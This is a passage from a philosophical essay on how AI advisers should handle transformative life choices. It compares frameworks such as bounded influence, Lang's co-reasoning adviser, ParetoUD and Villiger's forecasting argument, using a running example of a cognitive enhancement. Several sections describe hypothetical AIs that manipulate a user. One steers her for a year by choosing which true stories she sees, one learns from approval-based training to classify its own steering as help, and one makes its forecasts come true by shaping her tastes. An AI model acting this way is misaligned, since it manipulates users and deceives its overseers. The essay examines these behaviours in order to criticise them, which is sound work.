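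| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences within a set distance of a baseline | Arranging the procedure probably fails |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate | The clinic's lies fail, but a slanted choice of true stories may pass |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Preserve her options, more so when it is unsure what she wants | An irreversible procedure counts against itself |

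Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as any test that relies on the later self's judgment, and on its own it would permit the year of steering. Epistemic integrity might also permit it, unless the interviews left Ana with a false idea of how often people regret the procedure. Bounded influence therefore has to provide most of the protection.

That limit applies to the gap between the preferences Ana would be expected to have under the AI's policy and those she would be expected to have under the baseline. The gap at each step may not exceed a cap, and the sum of the gaps over all steps must stay within a budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula measures how far her expected preferences are from the baseline at each moment, so the cap also rules out slow change that ends far from the baseline.

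The budget has an odd effect on lasting changes. Suppose we measure the gap from 0 to 1. A tutor who gives a pupil a permanent liking for mathematics, with a gap of 0.05 a year, uses up 2.5 over fifty years. A feed that produces a two-year obsession, with a gap of 0.5 a year, uses up only 1. A low enough cap would rule out the obsession, but under the budget alone the tutor's change counts as worse because it lasts longer.

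Kanwal and Tran allow baselines other than inaction. An educational system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor, which would leave room for ordinary teaching. They also say that inaction is an inadequate baseline where a person's current course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, since the AI may then need to intervene to protect her agency. But someone has to choose the baseline, the cap and the budget, and the paper leaves all three open. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the method and have not tested it on people.

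### Where the tests disagree

The tests often give different answers to the same case, as four examples show.

| What happens | Would a better-informed self approve? | Did the person direct the change? | Is it what would have happened without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana explores the enhancement for a year with her AI's help and accepts | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Her AI steers her to accept, telling her only true things | Perhaps | Doubtful | No |
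| A clinic deceives her while her AI stands by | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Someone presses a button that makes everybody peaceful | Perhaps | No | No |

The baseline test is wrong about the clinic because it allows a change brought about by deception. It also fails to distinguish the AI that helped Ana explore from the AI that steered her. Those two cases differ only in who directed the change, which is a good reason to think Ammann has identified something the other tests miss.

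Ammann's test has a drawback too. In a discussion of her posts, she accepts that insisting on legitimacy means giving up some changes that would have been good from several points of view, and rejecting the peace button unless it worked through a process that secured legitimacy for everyone involved. She prefers this because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. Someone who thinks results matter more than procedure will think her test gives up too much, at least when the good is as large as world peace.

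An AI would also find some of these tests much easier to apply than others. It would have to predict the judgement of a person who has never existed to consult an ideal Ana, and it could use the baseline only by predicting a life that did not happen. Kanwal and Tran add that an AI cannot observe even a person's present preferences and beliefs, and has to infer them from what the person says and does. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems change people's views, but Ana's AI could not use an average effect to work out what it had done to her.

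The AI has better evidence about its own conduct. It can keep a record of which interviews it showed Ana, which it left out, whether she had asked, and whether it told her what it was doing. The record covers only part of what shapes her, since she also has friends, a job and a clinic that wants her business. Letting the AI judge the record is also risky. If its training rewarded it for Ana's approval, it may have learned to classify its own steering as help. Ana or somebody else could inspect the record instead, and Lang's adviser, which reasons such questions out with the user, would give her a natural occasion to do so.

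## The view that the AI should leave the choice to the person

An AI could help Ana think about the enhancement and then leave the decision to her, so it would not have to work out which Ana is right. This view is most convincing if the person brings something to a transformative choice that no adviser can supply, however much it knows. Philosophers have suggested several candidates, some of which support the view better than others.

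### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution to the vampire problem is to choose on the basis of revelation, meaning whether one wants to discover what one's life and preferences would become. Ana can't know how good the enhanced life would be for her, but she can know whether she wants to find out. She can compare the value of finding out with the value of keeping her life as it is, so she can use the expected-value rule again. Paul adds that if Ana declines, she should do so because she prefers not to find out.

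The AI can ask Ana about the value of revelation, but this still relies on her present preferences, since her curiosity is one of them. If she left curiosity out when she rated accepting 2, she would have to value the discovery at more than 8 points for accepting to score higher than declining. Curiosity would also support many other choices, since someone who loves discovering who she could become has a similar reason to join a monastery, emigrate or accept the vampire's bite.

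*Choosing to be changed* argues that Paul's solution, revelation, neglects a person's practical identity, meaning the values, commitments and social roles that she endorses. In its example, Julia is a doctor in a small English town who is considering volunteering at a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. If she relied on revelation, she would ask whether she enjoys new experiences and finding out how they change her. Her better reason to go is that she cares about being a doctor and helping people in need, and that reason holds whatever the work turns out to be like. Similarly, if your friend's mother has died, you skip a football match to comfort him because you want to be a good friend, and you don't need to imagine how each evening would feel.

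Paul could reply that Julia's values may change in Syria, so her present identity is a poor guide. The critique's answer is that Julia wants her decision to express who she is now and need not worry about later changes she can neither control nor predict. This answer is less persuasive in Ana's case, because her AI can predict the change. It is also close to the view that an AI should follow a person's present wishes, and Derek's case is a problem for both, because he acted on his deepest ambition and came to hate the result.

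The critique's moral objection is stronger. If an expectant mother said she became pregnant to find out what parenthood was like, most of us would want to hear another reason too, such as wanting to love and care for a child. A husband would not be pleased to learn that his wife married him to see what marriage was like. The philosopher Shupe had similarly argued that when parents decide whether to give a deaf child a cochlear implant, the child's experience of it matters most. The critique extends this objection to career changes and emigration, because these also affect partners and families.

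Paul claims that revelation is the right basis for a transformative choice when people want to choose by what the experience will be like. She accepts that people can also rationally choose on other grounds. For example, a queen could rationally have a child because the country needs an heir. The critique accepts this limited role for revelation and adds that it can break a tie, as when someone values both family life and solitary travel and her other reasons do not settle whether to have a child. An AI adviser could therefore ask Ana whether she is curious, but it should also ask what she is committed to and whom her decision will affect.

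### Opting, converting and drifting

An AI can leave a choice to Ana only if she knows she is making one. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with two other ways people's lives change, drifting and converting. In the notes to *Big Decisions*, she points out that conversion need not be religious. She quotes the psychologist William James, who thought that a new passion such as love, ambition, revenge or patriotism could also convert someone. Her other examples are people who converted to communism and people who later abandoned it.

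If a person's wants are changing without her noticing, an AI that says nothing does not leave the choice to her, because she doesn't know she has one. Suppose Ana has turned down her friends' invitations for a year to work late. Her assistant could point this out and ask whether she wants to continue. That would influence her, but it would also give her a decision to make. If she asks for an irreversible procedure in the first week of a new passion, the assistant could ask her again a month later whether she wants it. Neither intervention requires the AI to judge which life is better.

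People may also discover what they want only while deciding. *Big Decisions* repeats a story about the psychologist Phoebe Ellsworth, who was considering a job at another university. Halfway through listing the pros and cons, she saw that the list was not coming out right and that she needed more pluses on the other side. Ullmann-Margalit also quotes a poem by Piet Hein that recommends tossing a coin, because while it is in the air you suddenly know what you are hoping for. McCoy and Ullman, in *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, ask whether people facing a transformative choice have any preferences to base it on. If they sometimes do not, an AI that measured Ana's preferences before she had thought about the enhancement would be measuring preferences she had not finished forming.

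### Creating reasons by committing

The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further and argues that a person can create reasons by choosing. Her paper *Transformative Choices* (2015) distinguishes choices that lead to a transforming event from choices that are themselves transforming. For Ana, the procedure would be a transforming event that follows her decision. But a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer as a doctor in a war zone may change who she is by making that choice, before she has treated anyone there.

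Most theories of rational choice assume that choosing something cannot itself give you a reason to choose it. This rules out what philosophers call bootstrapping. If choosing could create reasons without limit, a gangster could give himself a good reason to shoot his enemy's kneecaps just by deciding to do it. Chang rejects the assumption. She holds that we can create reasons by committing ourselves to an option, which is more than merely picking it, but that other reasons limit this power.

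Chang's model for such a commitment is romantic love. An existing norm gives you a reason to keep a promise, but Chang (2013), in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, argues that commitment to a partner itself gives you the special reasons of the relationship. Chang (2017) connects the idea to hard choices, in which the reasons we already have don't settle what to do. Lang, who draws on her work, describes the options in a hard choice as "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal, and the person has to make one of them worth choosing.

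If Chang is right, an AI could not find the answer to a hard choice by collecting more information about the person, because part of the answer does not exist until she commits herself. The AI could not make that commitment for her, just as a friend could not fall in love for her. This is a better argument for leaving the choice to her than one based on her curiosity or her present values, since an AI could in principle predict both.

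However, the argument applies only when the person's existing reasons do not settle the choice. Ana's present reasons favour declining by 10 to 2, which does not look like a hard choice. It would look more like one if she rated the options about equally and could not say which mattered more. Chang's account also needs a way to distinguish a commitment Ana makes herself from one a clinic's salesman has talked her into, so it is no better protected against manipulation than the other views.

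### Why a decision by algorithm feels impersonal

Many people who would welcome an AI's forecast would still not want it to make the decision. Bloom, a psychologist, and L. A. Paul, who wrote about vampires, try to explain why in *Uncomfortable Decisions*. They start with a joke in which a behavioural economist is agonising over a job offer from a more prestigious university that would take her farther from her ageing parents. When a friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and should weight the pros and cons and add them up, she yells at him that this is serious.

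Bloom and Paul think people reject such methods more because the method makes the decision than because they doubt its accuracy. We don't object to methods that only inform a decision, such as hotel ratings, survival statistics, or the list of pros and cons Charles Darwin made about marrying. Bloom and Paul trace the discomfort to a desire for autonomy and authenticity. Autonomy, in their sense, means making the decision yourself, even for foolish reasons, such as picking a hotel because its name reminds you of your honeymoon. Authenticity means choosing in a way that is true to yourself. For Paul, this requires imagining what each life would be like for you and judging the options by that.

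Their example of an algorithmic decision is an AI concierge that has collected masses of data about the economist and everyone else. It finds out which jobs people like her have enjoyed most, picks the one with the highest score and, for a small extra fee, declines the other on her behalf. Several ways of settling the job offer compare as follows:

| How the economist settles the matter | Autonomous? | Authentic in Paul's sense? |
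|---|---|---|
| She accurately imagines each life and picks one | Yes | Yes |
| The AI gives her the scores and she does the sum | Yes | No |
| The AI picks and turns the other job down | No | No |
| She hesitates until the offer lapses | No | No |

Paul objects to relying on the scores even when the economist makes the final decision. Suppose an AI predicts that you would be happier as a dentist, at +4, than as a pianist, at +2. As a pianist, you might still say that a life devoted to music is more satisfying. Whichever you become, you will be glad you did not become the other. If you follow the higher score, you cannot tell whether the AI has satisfied your preferences or replaced them. The same objection would apply to Ana's AI if it went ahead because the enhanced Ana's 12 is higher than 10.

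Bloom accepts that choices shape preferences and that people want more than happiness. But he says an AI could consider meaning and purpose too. Some studies suggest that parents have less pleasant experiences than people without children but find their lives more meaningful, and a prospective parent can learn this without having to imagine parenthood. He thinks people will be comfortable with such methods if they trust the data and make the final choice themselves. The two agree that what people want from their decisions is an empirical question. Research has begun on how much people follow an AI's advice.

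Authenticity in Paul's sense is a weak reason for leaving the choice to Ana, because she cannot accurately imagine the enhanced life either. Bloom and Paul acknowledge that transformative choices may not allow this kind of authentic decision. Chang also denies that consulting other people's experience makes a decision less one's own, since Ana can hear the evidence and still refuse the risk. Autonomy is a better reason, though insisting on it can leave a person worse off, as when a website picks books you enjoy more than the ones you choose yourself. But the website is better than you at satisfying a taste you already have, while an AI that overruled Ana could claim only to satisfy tastes she does not have now.

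### How Lang's adviser would reason with Ana

The AI can leave the decision to Ana without keeping quiet. Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which an adviser reasons together with its user. This is his answer to the Anchoring Problem, the question of whether to hold people to their earlier values.

The adviser begins by learning about the user through questionnaires, interviews and possibly records of her behaviour. Lang wants it to use both what she says and what she does, because people can lack insight into themselves and behavioural data may not show what an action meant.

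From this information it models the user as she is now and the self she aspires to be, both of which can change. When Ana asks for advice, the adviser compares the two and suggests what it thinks will bring her closer to her aspirations. The self Ana aspires to be is not the same as the self she would become. The enhanced Ana approves of the enhancement, but that gives Lang's adviser no reason to steer the present Ana towards it unless she aspires to be like that.

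If Ana rejects the adviser's picture of her, the adviser asks her questions. Lang's example is a user who has aspired to be a utilitarian, and so to do as much good as possible, but balks when the adviser suggests giving away his spare money. The adviser might ask whether he ever believed in utilitarianism, what he felt when he heard the suggestion, and whether he has met demands before that seemed too great. Guilt might be a sign that he still holds the value and is failing to live up to it, while feeling estranged from it suggests that he has changed. Lang warns that these signs can mislead, as guilt would have in Huckleberry Finn's case.

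The adviser then decides whether to revise its models. It needs little support for a small, well-explained change, but asks for more explanation of a sudden, large one. The user has to explain why the adviser should believe that he has changed, but he need not prove that his new values are correct. The adviser has to give its reasons too. If the evidence is unclear, it leaves the models as they are and waits. It refuses only to update its models without support, and does not veto what the user does.

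Suppose Ana has said for years that she wants to think more clearly, yet she rates the enhancement 2. The adviser could ask what puts her off. She might answer that she wants to become clearer by her own efforts, or that she is afraid of caring less about her sister. The first answer would mean that how she gets there matters to her. If she gave the second, the adviser could look into specific questions, such as whether patients' families noticed a change. Ana may still rate the enhancement 2 at the end of the conversation, but both of them will better understand why.

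The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalised AI tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang replies that the objection is good against an adviser that tells users what their aspirations are, but not against one that leaves them to settle their conflicts. The reply seems right as long as the user argues back. Lang admits that his adviser needs a user with some self-insight and patience for long discussion, and he leaves open how to design one for people who have little of either.

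### What the developers ask of their models

AI companies have adopted parts of this view. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider both a user's immediate interests and her long-term flourishing, and it accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that she would endorse on reflection.

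OpenAI set out similar aims in the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the Spec, a model should help users make their own best decisions and must not steer them in pursuit of an agenda of its own. OpenAI counts selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts as steering. These rules would forbid what Ana's AI did in the year it recommended only interviews with satisfied patients, even though everything in them was true.

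These documents are clearest about how the AI should behave, and less helpful when a person's long-term interests depend on which person she becomes. Asking whether someone would endorse her reliance on an AI after reflection is a sensible test, since most people can say whether they would be happy to depend on one for their tax return or their friendships. If a developer applied the same test to the enhancement, someone would have to decide whether the present Ana or the enhanced Ana should do the reflecting.

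### Acting only when no self objects

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD objective is a more cautious way of refusing to choose between selves, because it lets the AI act only if none of the person's possible selves would rate the result below doing nothing. It forbids the enhancement because the present Ana objects, even if the enhanced Ana would give accepting it a score of a thousand. The AI therefore cannot outweigh Ana's objection by making her later self more enthusiastic, as it could if the objective were a weighted sum of the selves' ratings.

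Now suppose the AI could also suggest a mathematics course or a reading group, and that the present Ana and the enhanced Ana are the only selves she could become:

| Option | Present Ana | Enhanced Ana | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Enhancement | 2 | 12 | No |
| Mathematics course | 11 | 3 | Yes |
| Reading group | 10.5 | 4 | Yes |

The AI should no longer do nothing, because both selves prefer either activity to doing nothing. But it has no way to choose between the activities, since the present Ana prefers the course and the enhanced Ana prefers the reading group. It could ask her. Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid deciding which kinds of influence are legitimate, and in a case like this it succeeds.

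ParetoUD, however, differs from leaving the choice to the person because it can require the AI to refuse her request. Suppose Ana thinks it over for a year, comes to rate accepting 11, and asks for the procedure. She could have joined a movement that opposes all enhancement, and as a member she would have rated accepting 0 and declining 10. She never joined, but that possible self still counts, so the AI must refuse. The more ways a person could change, the more possible selves can block what she asks for. An AI that respected Ana's autonomy would go by what she actually wants when she asks.

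The guarantee to each self also covers only expected totals over the whole period, so a policy can meet it and still have some chance of turning out badly. Carroll and colleagues worry more about excessive caution. They conclude that designers must trade off the risk of favouring inaction, if the AI acts only where the benefit is unambiguous, against the difficulty of judging what influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

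### Why holding back is not neutral

A critic will say that an AI can't avoid shaping Ana's life by staying out of her decision. If she declines the clinic's offer, her present life will keep changing her, and she may grow more attached to it. If the offer expires while the AI waits for her to decide, she loses the option without having chosen. Bloom and Paul do not count letting an offer lapse through indecision as an autonomous choice, so the AI would not have protected her autonomy by saying nothing.

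Advice has the same problem, because the AI has to put some considerations before others. Lang accepts that there is rarely, if ever, an unbiased way to convey information, and adds that an adviser with no influence would be useless. He is more concerned about what he calls the Interference Problem, in which an adviser's description of a user's values changes those values. A user who trusts the adviser's insight more than her own may accept something false about herself and then change to match it. He thinks the danger is greatest for people who are isolated or impressionable and consult the adviser constantly.

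Lang's main remedy is to let users choose how forceful their adviser should be, with a cautious default that uses only text and states facts as neutrally as it can. This helps, although a user may not be able to foresee how an adviser tailored to her will behave. Ana's AI could also tell her which considerations it put first and offer to argue the other side. It would still influence her, but she would have a chance to correct for it.

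The critic's point shows that leaving the choice to Ana isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that the AI may as well choose for her. A doctor who explains an operation badly has influenced the patient, but the patient can still ask questions, see another doctor or refuse. She can't do any of these if the doctor operates without asking. If the AI controls the only access to the procedure, it leaves the choice to Ana only if it is willing to go ahead when she has considered the matter and says yes, even if it thinks she is wrong.

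### Trials and small steps

Ana could learn more before she has to decide. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein discuss a small-step strategy, in which people approach a large decision through smaller ones that they can revise. Someone considering emigration can spend a summer abroad, and someone considering medicine can volunteer in a hospital. An AI adviser could look for such steps, arrange them, and ask afterwards what the person learned.

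A trial can change the preferences a person uses to judge it. Suppose Ana could have the full enhancement for a month. By the end she would have the enhanced preferences and would rate continuing 12 and stopping 1, so she would continue. Because the AI could predict this beforehand, offering her the trial would amount to arranging the procedure. It would be fairer to let the effect wear off before asking her to decide. She would then have her old preferences and some memory of the new life, so she would know more than she does today without having handed the decision to someone else. The AI should agree on this order with her in advance, because the enhanced Ana may not want the effect to wear off.

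A trial works only if the change wears off. A drug that sharpens Ana's mind for a few hours would show her what clear thinking feels like, but probably not how years of it would alter her friendships and ambitions. A trial long enough to show her that might permanently change her values. Small steps can also lead Ana to a life she would have refused at the outset, so the AI should show her at each step how much has changed since she started.

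Some transformations cannot be tried first. Parenthood is one, because someone looking after a friend's baby can hand it back and does not have a parent's attachment to it. If Chang is right about love, a trial marriage has a similar limitation, because the couple have not yet made the commitment that would give them the reasons that come with marriage. Waiting can also remove an option. If an AI advises a woman of forty to take her time deciding whether to have a first child, it should also tell her that waiting lowers her chances of having one.

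## Whether an AI that understood people better would know what to do

Many people hope that AI systems will become safer as they get better at understanding what people want. A perceptive assistant can work out what a person meant instead of following a request to the letter. In Ana's case, the hope is that a perceptive enough AI would foresee how the enhancement would change her and so know whether to arrange it. This would require the AI to forecast how Ana would value her enhanced life, and the forecast would have to settle what the AI should do. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026) denies that either condition holds.

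### Villiger's argument that the data do not exist

Villiger assumes an ideal AI, which has no biases and draws the right conclusions whenever the relevant data exist. He agrees that it would help with ordinary choices. If you are about to eat shellfish for the first time, for example, it could tell you that the chance of an allergic reaction is roughly 3 per cent and find descriptions of what one is like. But he thinks the data it would need for a transformative choice do not exist.

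Some courts use AI to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The system learns from records of which earlier prisoners committed another crime, and it produces a probability that means the same thing for everyone. To predict how much Ana would value the enhanced life, a system would need records of how much earlier patients valued theirs. But each patient's numbers would be on that patient's own scale. Pettigrew faced the same problem in comparing the different selves of one person. Villiger says the AI would have to match two points on Ana's scale with two points on the patients' scales, and he doubts that any such points exist.

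Developers could instead ask patients to rate their new lives in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", and then number the answers from 1 to 7. Villiger objects that the steps may not be equal in size, that Ana and the patients may mean different things by these words, and that how much someone likes a life is only part of its value.

The AI could also predict which option Ana would choose without considering values, much as Netflix predicts which films a viewer will pick. This works for films because viewers have seen many of them and know what they like. But the patients who accepted the enhancement did not know at the time whether it was the better option for them, so Villiger concludes that an AI cannot learn from their choices which option is better.

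He then considers the personalised patient preference predictor, a tool some medical ethicists have proposed for estimating what an incapacitated patient would choose. It would use the patient's own emails and social media posts as well as data about similar people. According to Villiger, the ethicist Schwan thinks it might even help justify overruling a patient who can still decide, if the decision goes against that patient's deeper commitments.

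Villiger thinks such a tool faces a dilemma because it must base its predictions either on other people's values or on the person's own values about different kinds of choices. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and the AI knows that she often watches baby videos. This helps only if the AI also knows how much people who watch baby videos tend to value parenthood, and then its prediction reflects those people's values. The AI could instead rely on her own history, and perhaps she has always enjoyed the options she wrote warmly about. But she has never made a choice like this one, and if nobody can know beforehand what parenthood is worth to them, her warm words may not predict anything.

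### Weaknesses in the argument

The problem of scales matters most when the options are close. If nearly all the patients who resembled Ana said they hated their new lives, the AI would not need to know whether the step from 1 to 2 on the rating scale is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Villiger accepts that a rational choice can rest on approximations and even some mistaken beliefs, so it isn't enough for him to show that ratings are imprecise.

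An AI may also be able to learn more from people's choices than he allows. Unlike a couple deciding on a first child, a couple deciding on a second know what parenthood is like. If most parents who resemble the first couple go on to have another child, that is some evidence of how such people value parenthood. The evidence is imperfect, because the first child may have changed what the parents want, and it is unavailable for something like Ana's procedure, which a patient undergoes only once.

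The dilemma about the preference predictor concerns where the values come from, not whether the forecast is accurate. A doctor who predicts how a drug will affect you also relies on how it affected other people, and you would not reject the prediction for that reason. The source will still matter to someone who agrees with Paul that you should choose from your own grasp of each life, but someone who just wants to know how she will fare will care whether the forecast is right. Researchers could check this by collecting what people write about parenthood before they have children and seeing, years later, whether those who wrote warmly were happier as parents. Villiger anticipates the reply that only accuracy matters and answers with a different argument, that even an accurate forecast would not tell Ana which self's values to go by.

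### Valuing what you cannot imagine

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the premise that Villiger takes from Paul. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they argue that people can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience before they have it. A mystery box shows how this might be possible. Suppose you can have either £10 or a sealed box, and you learn that nine out of ten such boxes held something that sold for £50, while the rest were empty. You cannot picture what is inside, but you can work out that a box is worth £45 on average, so you should take it.

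Paul could reply that the box is like the Super Bowl bet, since you already know what £50 is worth to you. The defender therefore has to show that you can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Sometimes you clearly can. Suppose you have broken a leg, and someone who has had both a broken leg and kidney stones tells you that the kidney stones were far worse. You then know something about how bad kidney stones would be, even though you cannot imagine the pain.

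Villiger's shellfish example relies on the same kind of knowledge, since people who have never had a severe allergic reaction must judge how bad it is from descriptions. He could answer that the reaction is not an entirely new kind of experience because nausea and fear are familiar, but parenthood also includes familiar feelings, such as tiredness, love and worry.

In *Models of Transformative Decision-Making*, Zimmerman and Ullman (2020) use computational models of how people think to argue that people can make informed decisions about unfamiliar things by drawing on their past experience, current preferences and knowledge of the world. For example, someone who loves strong cheese has some reason to try durian for the first time. An AI could reason the same way from far more examples, but its conclusions would be least reliable about things that are really new.

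Zimmerman and Ullman model a big decision as a choice between different selves. Their model lets people treat present and future satisfaction differently, and it separates what a future self would enjoy from what she would believe. It also measures how far a future self is from the present one, separately from how happy she would be. Ana could therefore be sure that her enhanced self would be happier and still decline because that self would be too unlike her. If people think this way, an AI that forecast only happiness would miss part of what they care about.

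Nathaniel Sharadin, in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015), argues that Paul's conclusion does not follow even if we grant many of her assumptions. He holds that what an experience feels like depends entirely on what the person is like and on facts about the experience that she can learn in advance. If he is right, the enhancement would feel the same to two people who were alike in every relevant way, so an AI could in principle learn how it would feel to Ana from someone like her.

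Even then, the AI might not know which facts about Ana are relevant. Paul could also object that the AI, like Mary in her black-and-white room, can't learn from facts alone what an experience is like. But the AI needs to know only how people like Ana have rated the enhanced life, not how it feels, so its task is easier than Mary's.

### How confident the AI would have to be

Suppose the AI predicts that Ana would rate her new life 12 with probability p, and that otherwise the procedure would go badly for her and she would rate it −8. If we count only the later self's ratings, the expected value of accepting is:

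12p − 8(1 − p) = 20p − 8

Declining is worth 10, so accepting is better only if p is above 0.9. The threshold is this high because a good result leaves Ana 2 points better off than declining, while a bad one leaves her 18 points worse off. If the bad result were worth −188, p would have to be above 0.99.

A forecast does not have to be almost perfect to help her. Suppose the AI examines Ana and predicts whether she will be glad or regretful, and that it is right about 85 per cent of the people in each group. The expected value of accepting then depends on how many patients like her are glad of the procedure:

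| Share of similar patients who are glad | Without the AI's forecast | If it predicts she will be glad | If it predicts regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 | −5 |
| 70% | 6 | 10.6 | −2.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 11.6 | 4.3 |

If half of similar patients are glad, Ana should decline no matter what the AI predicts, since even 9 is less than 10. If 70 per cent are glad, she should decline without a forecast but accept if the AI predicts she will be glad. With an AI this accurate, a favourable forecast justifies accepting only if more than about 61 per cent of similar patients are glad.

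It is hard to say which patients count as similar. Suppose 95 per cent of all patients are glad, but only 60 per cent of those who, like Ana, are very close to a sibling. Accepting is worth 11 if the AI uses the figure for all patients, so she should go ahead, but only 4 if it uses the figure for the smaller group, so she should not. The smaller group resembles her more closely, but if it contains only ten people, the 60 per cent may be due to chance. With more records the AI could define the group more narrowly, but each narrower group would be smaller, and the narrowest would contain only Ana.

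The philosopher Sarah Moss has raised a related difficulty, that a person may not know which reference class, or group of relevantly similar people, she belongs to. Ana may have an unmeasured trait that makes patients regret the procedure. Decision theory can handle some of this uncertainty. If the AI thinks the 95 and 60 per cent figures are equally likely to be right for her, it can average them to 77.5 per cent. Accepting is then worth 7.5, and she should decline. But the AI would need a reason to treat the two figures as equally likely, and a sceptic will doubt that it has one.

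Doctors and insurers face the same difficulty, and their forecasts are still useful. But they can check those forecasts against what happened to thousands of earlier patients and customers, and an AI advising on a new enhancement would have no such record at first.

### How much of the choice depends on the unknown part

An AI may not need to forecast what a new life will be like if the person's other reasons settle the choice. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, argue that this is common. They accept Paul's premise that nobody can know the subjective value of a transformative outcome, the value of what it is like to live through it. But they question whether this value is central to people's decisions.

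Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She gives her partner's wishes a weight of 0.4, the costs 0.35, and what parenthood will be like 0.25. Her partner very much wants a child, so having one gets the full 0.4. Their finances are adequate, so the costs add 0.175 to each option. Before she considers the experience, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if she would hate being a parent, the remaining 0.25 would raise the score for not having a child only to 0.425. She can therefore choose rationally without knowing what parenthood will be like.

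In general, the missing value cannot change the result if its weight is no greater than the gap between the two options on everything else. Once its weight reaches 0.5, it can outweigh all the other reasons together, and Reuter and Messerli consider it central from that point.

Reuter and Messerli asked participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to imagine facing a transformative choice. To find out what weights people use, they had the participants rate the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. For the choice about parenthood, they excluded people who already had children, which left 53 participants.

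| Consideration in deciding whether to have a child | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 |
| External factors such as cost | 8.26 |
| Fit with one's goals in life | 7.85 |
| Imagining what being a parent will feel like | 7.68 |

The differences among these four were not statistically significant. Participants also rated reading about the pros and cons, and whether they would be happy to become a person with different preferences. A second group, which considered becoming a vampire, rated openness to change highest (7.18) and the imagined experience second (6.79). A third group, which had to choose between living on Earth under alien rule and moving to an unknown planet, rated the imagined experience highest (7.15).

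Reuter and Messerli then converted each person's ratings into weights. In the parenthood case, the experience itself received 17 per cent of the weight on average. They had not asked participants whether each of the other five considerations counted for or against having a child, so they calculated the result for all 32 combinations, treating each consideration as wholly for or wholly against. On average, the missing value of the experience made no difference in about 65 per cent of the combinations, and only 6 of the 53 participants had less than a 50 per cent chance of being able to choose rationally. In the alien case, the average was 59 per cent.

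The 17 per cent is less striking than it seems, because each of six equally important considerations would get 16.7 per cent. If the questionnaire had offered only cost and the imagined experience, the average ratings would have given the experience about 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent at which Reuter and Messerli would call it central. Some of the listed considerations are also ways of gathering information. Someone who talks to her partner or reads about parenthood may be trying to find out what it will be like. The 65 per cent assumes all 32 combinations are equally likely, which may not be true of people facing the choice.

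The model also limits how much the unknown experience can matter, because the experience's value can only range from 0 to 1. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, points out that relying on the known values conflicts with Paul's argument that subjective value can always swamp them. If becoming a parent could be far worse than any cost the woman has considered, the 0.25 does not capture the risk.

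An AI adviser could still use the method. It could ask Ana what matters to her and calculate whether the unknown part could change the answer. If not, the AI could tell her so and stop forecasting. But the calculation would use the weights she gives those things now, and the enhancement might change them.

### Predicting answers and simulating a future self

Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices*, are more hopeful than Villiger about personal forecasts. They describe a "digital life model," a system that does not yet exist. It would combine an AI simulation of a person's mind with a model of her circumstances, and simulate perhaps hundreds of ways her life might go after each choice. She would see a few typical life paths, each with a range of likelihoods and a story told from the viewpoint of her future self on that path.

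They cite several studies as evidence that this may be feasible. In one, AI simulations built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In another, language models given 60 pieces of a person's conversation predicted that person's survey answers with 80 per cent accuracy. A third study used common personal data to predict which treatments people would want in hypothetical cases, and its predictions were more accurate than those of most human surrogates.

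These results concern answers that people could already give, but Ana cannot yet give the answer that an AI would have to forecast about her enhancement, and the procedure may change the traits the AI would use to predict it. Researchers could test such forecasts more directly by building a simulation of each person before a change such as emigration, then comparing its predictions with what the person thinks several years later. This would show how well the simulation forecast the life each person chose, but researchers could never check its forecasts about the lives people turned down.

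Register and colleagues acknowledge many limits on what an AI could predict about a person's life. Small differences at the start can change its course. An AI might not foresee a spiritual experience or the onset of schizophrenia, and a forecast about a relationship depends on two people. The forecast may also change the outcome, because people may live up to a prediction or rebel against it. Register and colleagues suggest starting with careers and education, where data are easier to get and the risks are smaller.

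An AI can also make its predictions come true. Villiger, drawing on Sharadin's later work, describes a film service that wrongly predicts that you will like a certain kind of film. It can become more accurate by correcting the prediction or by recommending such films until you like them, since people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. An AI that scored well for accurate forecasts about Ana would therefore have an incentive to influence her, even if nobody had told it to please her.

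*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler system of this kind on 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each participant named two options for an important decision they had not yet made, such as going to medical school or changing jobs. The system aged the participant's photograph by 30 years, copied their voice, and let them talk for several minutes with a future self who had chosen one of the options. Some participants met one future self, some met one for each option, and some also met a third who had taken an option the system came up with. A control group thought the decision over without AI.

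| What the participants met | Change measured | Share who made it | Share in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future self who took option A | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| A future self who took option B | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One future self for each option | Moved to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Three future selves, one with a new option | Took the new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

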